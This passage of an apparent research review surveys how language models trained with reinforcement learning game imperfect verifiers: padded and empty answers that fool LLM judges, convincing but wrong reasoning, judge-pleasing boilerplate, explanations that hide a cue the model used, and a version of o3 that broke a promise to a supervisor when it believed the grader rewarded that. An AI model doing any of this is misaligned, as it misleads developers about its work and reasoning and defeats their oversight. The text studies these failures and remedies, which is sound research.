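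The team also trained the explainer on nine real policies and tested it on five others. None of the flawed verifiers did measurable damage in this setting, but the task was too easy to be a good test. Most decisions had reasons of only one or two features, and even the exact reward gave no signal in 85 of 150 steps. The explainer that had learned to pad on the artificial policies kept padding when it explained the five test policies. Its recall was 0.965 and its precision 0.702, yet its combined score was the highest of the six models compared, though not by a significant margin. A developer who looked only at the combined score could have chosen the padded explanations.

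The models in the study had at most about 4 billion parameters, and every task involved policies, so the kinds of failure are more likely to apply to other explainers than any of the numbers are.

### Why the LLM judge did no harm

The explainer trained with a Claude Haiku verifier scored 0.865, level with the one trained on the exact reward. This was a surprise, because the verifier had scored the untrained explainer's output too high, at 0.884 when the true score was 0.731.

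Haiku, however, only read each explanation and listed the features it cited. A program then compared the list with the true reasons to determine which features were relevant, and it deducted marks for irrelevant ones, so padding didn't raise the score.

The judge for an ordinary explainer has to decide relevance itself, so this single run is weak evidence that such a judge would be safe. But it suggests dividing the work. A language model could list the claims in an explanation, and a stricter check could compare each claim with the evidence. In the bench explanation, "the adult is resting on a bench" would then be a separate claim that matches nothing in the premise. The comparison would still need a model, because few explanations come with a computable list of reasons.

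### Answers with nothing in them

Padded explanations still include the real reason, but judges can also reward responses that contain no reasons at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was supposed to compare each response with a reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL distance from the starting model rose sharply. The model had learned to write a stock phrase that normally introduces a solution, then stop.

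The team tested ten empty responses, some of them just a punctuation mark, on many judges. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3-70B accepted one stock phrase on roughly 60% to 90% of questions, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o accepted punctuation alone on up to 35%. But on a set of questions from many subjects, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1% of the empty responses on average.

Distillation seems to have helped here. On the many-subject questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51.4% of the empty responses, while its distilled copy from *Crossing the Reward Bridge* accepted 0.1%. Perhaps the copy's training data included few verdicts on such responses, so it never learned to accept them. But on another set of reasoning questions, the copy accepted some of them about 11% of the time, so developers can't assume that a distilled copy is free of its judge's errors.

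Zhao and colleagues almost eliminated the problem by adding training data. They cut 20,000 ordinary responses to their first sentence, labelled them as wrong, and added them to the verifier's original 160,000 examples. The new verifier rejected nearly every empty response, even though none of the ten test responses appeared in the added data. On normal responses, it agreed with GPT-4o as closely as the old verifier had (a kappa of 0.91).

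Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote, didn't reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt did, but an explanation verifier can't use this fix because it needs to see the premise and hypothesis. Training the verifier on truncated explanations labelled as bad would be a better option.

### Wrong reasoning that looks right

Readers can easily spot empty responses, but errors in otherwise convincing reasoning are harder to find. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training can increase these errors too.

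In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over the ones it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer in a compact format without its usual long reasoning. After two rounds, the judge's approval had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%.

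The wrongly accepted answers became shorter on average and neatly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same training method and data, the judge's approval stayed level and accuracy rose by about three points. The judge's errors, rather than DPO itself, therefore caused the inflated approval.

Approval can't exceed 100%, so the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed 100% minus accuracy. At 20% accuracy, the gap can be up to 80 points, and the trained model's gap was 74. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap reached only nine points. If explanations follow the same pattern, looking convincing can raise the reward most for an explainer that rarely writes good explanations.

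When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, approval inflated in three of five runs. Gemma's answers got longer in those runs, whereas Qwen's wrongly accepted answers had got shorter, so length is not a reliable warning sign.

### Why more judges didn't close the gap

Requiring judges from different companies to agree can still let most wrong answers through. Zhou had Qwen, Llama and Gemma models score the trained model's answers and accepted only those that all three approved. The panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and an average of 65% across three runs.

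In the run with the 55% result, the three judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, all three would have accepted 47% of them. Most of the failure therefore came from the judges' individual error rates, and the rest came from their tendency to accept the same wrong answers. Before training, the panel accepted 44%, compared with the 24% expected from independent errors, so the judges already shared many errors.

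Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible. Training makes wrong answers look more plausible, so every judge accepts more of them. A majority vote or a unanimity rule only changes how plausible an answer has to look to be accepted.

Training with the panel as the reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by a larger Qwen model not used in the training also rose, from 56% to 85%. Different judges would help only if at least one of them checked something other than plausibility.

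### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is a "de-anchored" reward, for which the judge solves the problem without seeing the proposed answer, then accepts that answer only if it matches the judge's own. An ordinary judge reads the proposed answer first, which biases its reasoning towards that answer.

The judge can then accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. A judge that solves 93% of the problems can accept at most 7% of wrong answers. In practice, Qwen3-4B accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

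The judge also accepted about 1% of wrong answers when it could see the proposed answer but had to write down its own before comparing the two, so hiding the proposed answer wasn't essential. Merely telling the judge to recompute the solution left the rate at 72%. Extra computation may explain part of the improvement, at least in the Gemma experiment, where the ordinary judge had 256 tokens for its verdict and the solver had 2,048.

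When used as the training reward, the de-anchored judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers from the Qwen model. This prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy at maths stayed flat.

The method needs a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, having the judge commit to an answer first helped an 8-billion-parameter model but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse, because most of the smaller model's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, and Zhou leaves open-ended text to future work.

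That is a serious limit for explanations. If the judge commits only to a label, the bench explanation passes because its label is correct. To reject it, the judge would have to write its own reasons before reading the explainer's, and still recognise that different reasons can be sound. A one-pass verifier can't do this, but the judge could when labelling the verifier's training data.

### The judge's favourite vocabulary

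A judge that compares an explanation with a reference can still reward wording more than content. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that checked contracts for rule violations and explained what it found. A language model judged whether each explanation agreed with a human reviewer's, and another model kept rewriting the system's instructions to raise the score.

The judge gave extra credit for certain standard terms. The rewriting model exploited this by changing the instructions so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at finding violations.

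The same weakness also made the judge reject good explanations. In one case, the system and the reviewer agreed that a revenue target didn't belong in a contract. They gave different but valid reasons, and the judge failed the system for leaving out a stock phrase. This kind of error withholds reward from a good explanation and also gives the explainer an incentive to add the phrase.

Wahi's optimiser changed a prompt rather than the model's weights, and each contract-rule test set had fewer than 20 cases. Reinforcement learning could probably find the same shortcut, because a fixed opening is easy to learn and works on every input.

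### Habits that spread without paying

Some odd habits spread even though the verifier gives no credit for them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection:

change = covariance of reward and trait / average reward

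Suppose the verifier accepts half of the explanations, and 60% of the accepted ones have a formal tone, compared with 40% of the rejected ones. Dividing the covariance between formality and reward (0.05) by the average reward (0.5) gives 0.1, so a model that copies only the accepted explanations goes from being formal 50% of the time to 60%. Tone itself may have no effect on the verifier's decisions. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from this approach closely matched how traits changed in models trained with GRPO.

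A habit can spread during training because the verifier rewards it, or only because it occurs alongside something else the verifier rewards. To tell which, a developer can add the habit to a bad explanation. If the score rises, the verifier is rewarding the habit itself.

### Learning to please the grader

All the exploits so far depend on one verifier's particular errors. A model might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

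Two copies of each version were trained on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
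|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's choice depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the model also sided with the grader against users or developers more often as training went on. Its preferences between two non-grader parties changed comparatively little.

This may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. *Physics of RL* offers one possible reason for such differences. In its toy mathematical model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely because a general strategy works in many tasks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures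 make a trait more common, which could help test such explanations.

If that hypothesis is right, an explainer trained on one kind of text with one verifier is under less pressure to learn a general strategy, and it seems more likely to learn a trick that works on that verifier. The risk may be greater if the developer starts from a model that has had a lot of varied reinforcement learning, because that model may already tend to look for what the grader rewards.

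These errors leave different traces, and some leave none in the text:

| Verifier error | Resulting behaviour | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards sufficient reasons without penalising irrelevant ones | Explanations cite almost everything | More reasons per explanation, often with no increase in length |
| Checks only the label | The explainer repeats the label and learns little about reasons | Equal scores within most groups |
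| Misreads explanations at random | Learning slows or quality falls | Low verifier scores; rambling or contradictory text |
| Gives wrong scores but ranks explanations correctly | Quality improves almost normally | Scores differ from human ratings, but the rankings agree |
| Accepts empty responses | The explainer writes a stock opening and stops | Length collapses and KL distance jumps |
| Rewards whatever looks right | Tidy, convincing reasoning with mistakes in it | No reliable sign in the text; approval rises while accuracy on hidden answers doesn't |
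| Favours certain terms | Boilerplate built around those terms | The same wording in unrelated cases |
| Rewards diverge from what the developer wants across many tasks | The model may follow whatever it believes the grader wants | Behaviour changes with the model's beliefs about the grader |

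## Checking whether the explanation gives the model's own reason

A better verifier could in principle catch padded, empty and invented explanations. But even one that scored every text perfectly couldn't determine whether an explanation gives the model's own reason, because that depends on how the model reached its decision, and the verifier receives only the text.

### Two classifiers, one explanation

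The two classifiers described earlier both label the stick pair a contradiction. The first responds only to the word "empty-handed", and the second compares the stick with the empty hands. The stick explanation is faithful only for the second, but the verifier has to give it the same score in both cases.

If each classifier supplied half of the explanations, a perfectly calibrated faithfulness verifier would give every explanation a score of 0.5. A larger verifier, more labels or a panel of judges wouldn't help, because none of them adds information about the classifiers.

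Rewarding plausibility or groundedness can make explanations less faithful to the model's own reason. The premise doesn't support the first classifier's real reason, so a competent judge of groundedness would score that reason below the stick explanation. A better verifier would therefore train the explainer more reliably to give a false account of that classifier. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward model that sees only text can't distinguish genuine reasoning from a justification added afterwards. The same limit applies to VERITAS, whose "faithfulness" score measures groundedness.

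Behavior on other inputs can distinguish the two classifiers. Suppose the developer changes the premise to "An adult dressed in black has nothing in their hands" and keeps the hypothesis. The first classifier still outputs "contradiction", while the second switches to "neutral", because the adult may or may not be walking away.

This works only if the change affects the two classifiers differently. A third classifier might check for "holds" in the premise and "empty-handed" in the hypothesis, regardless of their meaning. It would also change its answer here, so this edit can't separate it from the second. A premise in which the adult "holds a conversation" would separate them. *SIFT* (2026) proves more generally that if two mechanisms respond identically to every alteration a detector can make, neither a larger detector nor more data of the same kind can distinguish them. The detector needs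 other alterations or access to the model's internal states.

This assumes a model made the decision. If the developer supplies the correct label and asks for a reason, there is no model decision for the explanation to be faithful to, so the explanation should be judged by its groundedness.

### How a reward can favour concealment

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a model a useful cue and told the model not to use it. In their Math Book setting, Llama 3.1 8B answered multiple-choice algebra problems. Each prompt contained a solution to the problem and an instruction not to use it. In BiasQA, the model chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

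To see whether the model used the cue anyway, they replaced the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". In Math Book, accuracy was 18.1 points higher with the right solution in the prompt, but the share of explanations in which the model admitted using the solutions differed by only 1.6 points.

An ordinary reward model gave correct answers high scores but lowered the score if the explanation admitted using the solutions. It could not penalise a model for using them without admitting it. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 16 sampled responses, accuracy in Math Book rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Much of the accuracy gain probably came from picking better answers in general, because the advantage of having the solution narrowed from 18.8 to 15.0 points. The BiasQA result is clearer. Stereotypical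 answers rose from 56.7% to 72.4%, and the profession's effect on them grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose only from 23.3% to 30.3%.

Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model the missing information. They ran the model again without the cue, and if its answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting that the model had used the cue. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the model gave the answer the cue favoured and changed it without the cue. The reward model needed no retraining.

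They used the resulting scores to choose pairs for DPO. The table shows how often the trained models gave unfaithful explanations. An explanation was unfaithful if it didn't mention the cue even though the model gave the favoured answer only when the cue was present.

| Reward model used to choose the pairs | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 27 billion parameters, text only | 27.2% | 20.8% |
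| The same, told of any change in the answer | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| The same, stricter version | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, text only | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| The same, told of any change in the answer | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| The same, stricter version | 22.8% | 7.4% |

The extra information helped a lot in BiasQA but only a little in Math Book. The text-only reward didn't always do harm, since with the smaller reward model the BiasQA results ended about where they started. In both of these controlled settings, the researchers also knew which cue to remove, but a developer who doesn't suspect the word "empty-handed" wouldn't think to test it.

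The added sentence appears whether or not the explanation admits using the cue, so it removes the benefit of hiding the cue but doesn't specifically reward admitting it. A developer could give a distilled verifier the same kind of note, for example "the decision stayed the same when the stick was removed", but would need to include such notes in the verifier's training data so that it learned to use them.

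### When the reasoning comes before the answer

If a model writes its reasoning before its answer, a developer can also check whether the answer depends on that reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models rewarded only for correct answers.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after k tokens and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability it then gives to its eventual answer, and p_T the probability after all T tokens:

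CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions. It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability of "contradiction" stays at 0.55 until the end of the reasoning and then jumps to 0.90, CIR is about 0.08 in natural-log units. A jump from 0.05 to 0.95 would give about 0.49. An easy pair therefore can't score very high, because the model already gives the answer substantial probability before the reasoning ends. CIR also doesn't suit explanations written after the label, since a label can't depend on text that doesn't exist yet.

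The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the reasoning points to one answer without help from the question. The researchers delete any exact statement of the answer, then ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two replies match and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this test is lenient. The bench explanation would probably score 1, because it points to a contradiction with or without the two sentences. The restatement might also score 1, because "contradicts" isn't an exact match for "contradiction", so it wouldn't be deleted.

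They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 tasks, ranging from geometry to matrix manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On the 18 tasks that ended with a CIR below 0.1, the model's answer was largely fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

A low CIR may mean that the model didn't need any reasoning, rather than that it is hiding its real reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that training the model to answer directly, instead of with reasoning, raised its accuracy by about 5 points on the tasks where both measures had ended up low and lowered it by 18 points on the others. Either way, the reasoning the model writes for the first group of tasks doesn't explain how it solved them.

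Two remedies worked. In one, the researchers took eight tasks where CIR and SR were both near zero and trained the model on 64 examples of o3-mini's reasoning, without the final answers, before the usual reinforcement learning. CIR reached about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without the examples, and SR reached about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved.

The other remedy adds CIR or SR to the reward for correct answers, with a weight of 1. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and scored the reasoning again, and the gains remained. CIR is highest when the answer stays improbable until the last moment, so a model might also increase its CIR reward by putting the decisive step at the end of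 a long, irrelevant text.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

The label-probability scores discussed earlier test whether a reader can guess the decision the model has already made. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) instead rewards reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would decide if given a different input.

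Suppose a prompt contains the stick pair and the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the hypothesis follows from the premise." The model agrees with the professor, but it would have answered correctly without that sentence. A second model, the simulator, reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the model would answer if the sentence were removed. If the reasoning attributes the answer to the professor's opinion, the simulator can predict that the answer would change. If the reasoning contains an invented argument about sticks instead, the simulator will probably predict no change and be wrong.

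The model may produce faithful reasoning too rarely to learn it from its own samples. When the simulator fails, the model therefore rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and training keeps the rewrite only if the simulator then succeeds. Training with these rewrites was about five times as fast as reinforcement learning alone. It left the reasoning at about the same length, while reinforcement learning lengthened it from 137 words to 187.

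| What the reasoning had to reveal | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of a cue on SNLI pairs (share detected) | gpt-oss-120b | 12% | 87% |
| Influence of a cue for an answer (balanced score) | Qwen3-235B | 34% | 72% |
| Influence of a cue against an answer (balanced score) | Qwen3-235B | 53% | 57% |
| Answers to altered SNLI questions (points gained by reading the reasoning) | gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 | 2.4 |
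| Answers to altered ethics questions (the same) | gpt-oss-120b | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The balanced score is the geometric mean of the share of cue-driven answers the simulator detects and the share of unaffected answers it correctly identifies as unaffected. A model whose explanations always attributed the answer to the cue would therefore score zero. On the SNLI pairs, which come from the same collection as the stick pair, false alarms stayed below 3%, so the model had learned to distinguish cue-driven answers from unaffected ones.

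The gain carried over to cues that the model hadn't trained on, but not to cues that count against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Improvements were also small on altered questions with no planted cue, which are closer to the questions an ordinary explainer faces. On two of the four datasets, the simulator did better on these altered questions only because the model's answers had become more predictable. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and altered questions, so a developer can't assume that training on one will improve explanations on the other.

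This training doesn't stop the model from relying on a cue. In one example, the trained model reasoned that eating a husband's last donut without asking was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to the user's view and gave the opposite answer. That is bad judgement, but the explanation is useful because it shows what went wrong.

### Rewarding the mention of what mattered

A simulator costs a model call for each explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, replaced it with a word match. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question and compare the model's decisions with and without it. The model then explains its decision on the altered question:

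reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the decision, otherwise 0

In the paper's example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's decision is that Jordan wants to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" changes the decision to Jordan wanting to take credit, so the explanation should now mention the secrecy. If the decision had stayed the same, an explanation that mentioned the secrecy would have lost the reward.

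The insertion changed the decision in half of the cases, so always or never mentioning it would earn an average reward of 0.5. Both strategies would score zero on the test, which measures the correlation between mentioning the insertion and being influenced by it. Training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO raised this correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664 on familiar datasets and 0.691 on unfamiliar ones. If both kinds of error were equally common, a correlation of 0.691 would mean that the model correctly mentioned or omitted the insertion in about 85% of cases.

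With supervised training, by contrast, the models learned to predict whether an insertion had changed their decision, but they still didn't mention the insertion when they explained the decision. A model can apparently recognise an influence and leave it out of its explanation, so training it to recognise influences isn't enough to make it report them.

Some of these figures may be copying errors, because the paper gives the same two scores on user opinions, 0.664 and 0.607, for supervised training and reinforcement learning, and attributes the 0.691 to both methods. Also, before training began, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions were influential. Some of those labels may have become outdated as the model changed, and the score could have risen partly because the model's decisions moved towards the labels. They didn't measure this.

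The researchers checked for two ways the model could game the reward. Explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no insertion, which reduces the risk of a wrong mention but also gives the reader less information. The share of words copied from the prompt didn't rise significantly when the model correctly mentioned an insertion. This rules out copying large parts of the prompt, but the model could still have slipped in the one word that earns the reward. Nobody rated whether the explanations described the word's influence sensibly.

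The skill hardly transferred between kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached only 0.178 on user opinions, and the other combinations did no better. A model that learns to disclose an inserted word such as "secretly" may still fail to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion.

### How stating fewer reasons can raise the score

Explanations usually give several reasons. An obvious extension is to alter each one and average the effects, but this gives the explainer an incentive to state fewer of them. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied this with an agent that designs machine-learning models and explains its choices. If the agent claims that a feature of the data is important, their verifier removes the feature, retrains the model and measures how much performance drops. An explanation's score is the average drop over its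 claims. If k of n claims matter and those cause an average drop of Δ, then:

expected score = (k / n) × Δ

If an explanation makes n claims, deleting one that doesn't matter multiplies its score by n / (n − 1). For example, if an explanation makes eight claims, and two cause drops of 10 points each while the other six cause none, its score is 2.5. Deleting one of those six raises the score to 2.9, and deleting all six raises it to 10.

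Up to that point, the incentive is useful because it discourages the citation padding that *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports. But the average also rewards leaving out real reasons that matter less. If three reasons cause drops of 30, 5 and 5 points, stating all of them scores 13.3, while stating only the strongest scores 30.

The agent didn't discover this trick unaided. When Lee and colleagues varied the verifier's weight from 0 to 20, the number of claims didn't fall significantly. When they explained the scoring rule and told the agent to make fewer claims, it made 18% to 35% fewer on four of six datasets. They caution that the search had little chance to find the trick, because most runs had fewer than 20 proposals and the feedback didn't show the number of claims. GRPO would probably find it more easily. It compares several explanations of the same decision, so a shorter list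 with the same strong reason would immediately get a positive advantage.

When the agent could test features before committing to an explanation, the share of claims that passed on a credit-scoring dataset rose from 40% to 50%, but the explanation score on held-out data fell from 0.034 to 0.016. A developer who recorded only the pass rate would have seen an improvement. The agent may have been choosing claims that passed without understanding its design any better. Some of the fall could come from special scoring rules for small models, and the experiments used only one language model.

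A developer can reduce the incentive by also penalising missed reasons. Cheah and colleagues' reward penalises leaving out an influential inserted word as much as mentioning an irrelevant one, but it doesn't cover influences that nobody thought to insert.

### Gains on one measure may not carry over

Each of these rewards defines faithfulness by a particular test, and a model can improve on one test without improving on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled several chains of reasoning for each question, scored them on one measure of faithfulness, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring ones, with or without using the lowest-scoring ones as bad examples. They then scored the trained model on other measures.

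Four measures alter the model's reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with meaningless symbols, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. If the model relies on that reasoning, its answer should stay the same after the paraphrase and change after the other three edits. Another measure makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes.

Training on one of the first four measures improved another of them in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If training had no systematic effect on the other measures, about 36 of each 72 would improve by chance, so the gains transfer somewhat, but not reliably. Training on the unlearning measure improved the other measures more reliably, in 47 of 55 comparisons, so Sun and colleagues recommend it as a target. But that measure is slow to compute, and even training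 on it directly raised it by only about 0.05 on the science questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three models had 4 to 8 billion parameters.

One would expect partial transfer if the measures test different properties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that reasoning can be enough to determine an answer without causing it, and can contribute to an answer while omitting something else that affected it. The same test can also give different results with different graders. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

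### What a model's internal states can and can't establish

The text alone can't settle whether an explanation gives the model's own reason, so a developer might look inside the model. One approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal states while the model writes the explanation. If the probe succeeds, the label can be decoded from those states, but the explanation may not depend on it.

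In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models to make verified facts decodable in this way. In one experiment, a small model wrote a prose explanation of a program and then stated facts such as the program's running time. The probe read the correct facts from the model's internal states during the explanation 98.6% of the time, but the prose often described a different program. For a sorting algorithm, the model stated the correct running time among the facts, but its prose described adding up a list and gave the wrong running time.

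That example is less damning than it looks, because the training data deliberately paired programs with mismatched explanations. More generally, raising the weight of the training signal from 1 to 10,000 left the prose unchanged. The signal rewards what a probe can read from the model's internal states, but it doesn't reward the model for writing the right words.

A decodable label may also have no influence on the model's later claim. To test this with activation patching, the researchers ran a simple model on one example, copied its internal states over the rationale into a run on a second example, and checked which example the resulting claim matched. It matched the first example in 73% to 89% of cases in models trained for decodability, compared with 31% in a model without that training. Decodability and influence were therefore partly linked. But even though the probe could read the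 label perfectly in all the models trained for decodability, the claim still matched the second example in 11% to 25% of cases. Copying the states after the last layer never changed the claim, because by then it was too late to affect the computation.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model used it, a developer has to change something and see whether the output changes.

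### A short test

Changing the input is usually easier than changing internal states, and it works with any model the developer can run. The test below extends one in *Position* (2026) that alters the factors presented as decisive in the reasoning. The new test runs on the model whose decision is being explained, which may not be the explainer.

1. Take a few hundred explanations and list the factors each one cites. For the stick explanation, the cited factor is the stick in the adult's hand.
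2. Alter one cited factor and run the model again.
3. Return to the original input, alter an uncited factor with an edit of similar size, and run the model again. Include any shortcuts that seem likely, such as a user's opinion or a telltale word.
4. Compare how often the decision changes in the two conditions. If the model's output varies between runs, also repeat the unaltered inputs and see how often the decision changes by itself.

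The two classifiers from the start of this section would respond differently:

| Edit | Responds to "empty-handed" | Compares the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Cited factor: the adult "has nothing in their hands" | Contradiction | Neutral |
| Uncited factor: the adult is "dressed in blue" | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Uncited wording: the hypothesis has "with nothing in their hands" for "empty-handed" | Probably changes | Contradiction |

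Suppose that, across 200 explanations, editing a cited factor changes the decision 60% of the time and editing an uncited one changes it 10% of the time. The difference is 50 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight. If the verifier's score rises during training but this difference doesn't, the explanations have probably become more convincing without becoming more faithful.

A single result can mislead whether or not the decision changes. If the premise also said that the adult was sitting down, removing the stick might not change the decision, because sitting also contradicts walking away. The stick could still be one of the model's reasons, so the developer should alter both facts together before calling the explanation unfaithful. If an uncited factor changes the decision, the explanation may only be incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues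 that a short explanation can't reasonably include every influence. How much it may omit depends on its purpose. An explanation for a court should mention a user's opinion that changed the outcome, even if every reason it gives is real.

If the test also supplies the training reward, the developer should keep some kinds of edit out of training and use them only for measurement. The poor transfer from one kind of cue to another suggests that a model can learn to disclose the kinds of factor tested in training and still omit others.

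## Auditing the verifier before training and correcting it during training

A developer can't fix every error in a distilled verifier before training starts, so it helps to know which one the explainer will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that two measurements made before training can usually predict this.

### Exposure

A bad pattern spreads under GRPO only if the model writes it and the verifier accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates. Propensity is the share of the model's outputs that show the pattern before reinforcement learning, and the false-positive rate is how often the verifier accepts it:

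exposure = samples per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Suppose each training step uses 256 samples. If 2% of them show a pattern that the verifier accepts with probability 0.61, the pattern produces 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or about 3.1, false rewards per step. A second pattern has a higher false-positive rate of 0.90 but appears in only 0.5% of the samples, so it produces about 1.2 false rewards per step, and the first pattern should spread first.

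One of the study's runs had almost these numbers, with exposures of 3.3 and 1.35. The model began exploiting the first pattern at step 60. The prediction made before training was step 82, with a 90% range of 44 to 153.

### How well exposure predicted exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems. Its only reward came from a judge that compared its answer with a reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone curly bracket, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

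The model almost never wrote these patterns on its own. They appeared in 19 of 174,760 responses, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. The team therefore planted them by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the set with each pattern. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples. The team rotated the percentages across three starting models, so each judge evaluated the same pattern at three different frequencies.

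To measure each false-positive rate, the researchers gave the judge the pattern as the answer to 471 problems. They measured propensity on 4,000 samples. The 36 main runs used seven judges and included three controls without planted patterns. The model exploited a pattern in 12 runs, none of which were controls.

| Predictor | First exploited pattern ranked highest | Chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one |
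|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 97.4% |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 93.7% |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 84.7% |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the four main judges. The false-positive rate alone does nearly as well as exposure there, so exposure mostly helps with predicting which pattern is exploited first. Six further runs had only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure correctly predicted the first one exploited in all six.

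The model exploited the verifier only on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, even an exposure of 9.4 had no effect. Acceptances are rarer on hard problems and so get larger advantages. A false acceptance on a hard problem got about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

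A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the trained model would exploit it. After one 1.5-billion-parameter judge was fine-tuned as a verifier, its accuracy rose from 0.933 to 0.979, but the share of problems on which it accepted the lone bracket also rose, from 13% to 63%. On hard problems, the trained model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base judge in one of three. It never exploited the half-billion-parameter xVerify, which accepted each planted answer on at most 0.4% of problems. xVerify's accuracy was 0.985, slightly below the 0.987 of a 7-billion-parameter judge that the model did exploit.

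Blocking one pattern didn't stop the model from exploiting another. When the team repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the model had exploited first, exploitation of another began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs. A pattern with low initial exposure can also rise later. In six runs, a second pattern rose after the first, and in one of these the second pattern's initial exposure was only 0.89. In all six, the second pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

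### Applying the audit to explanations

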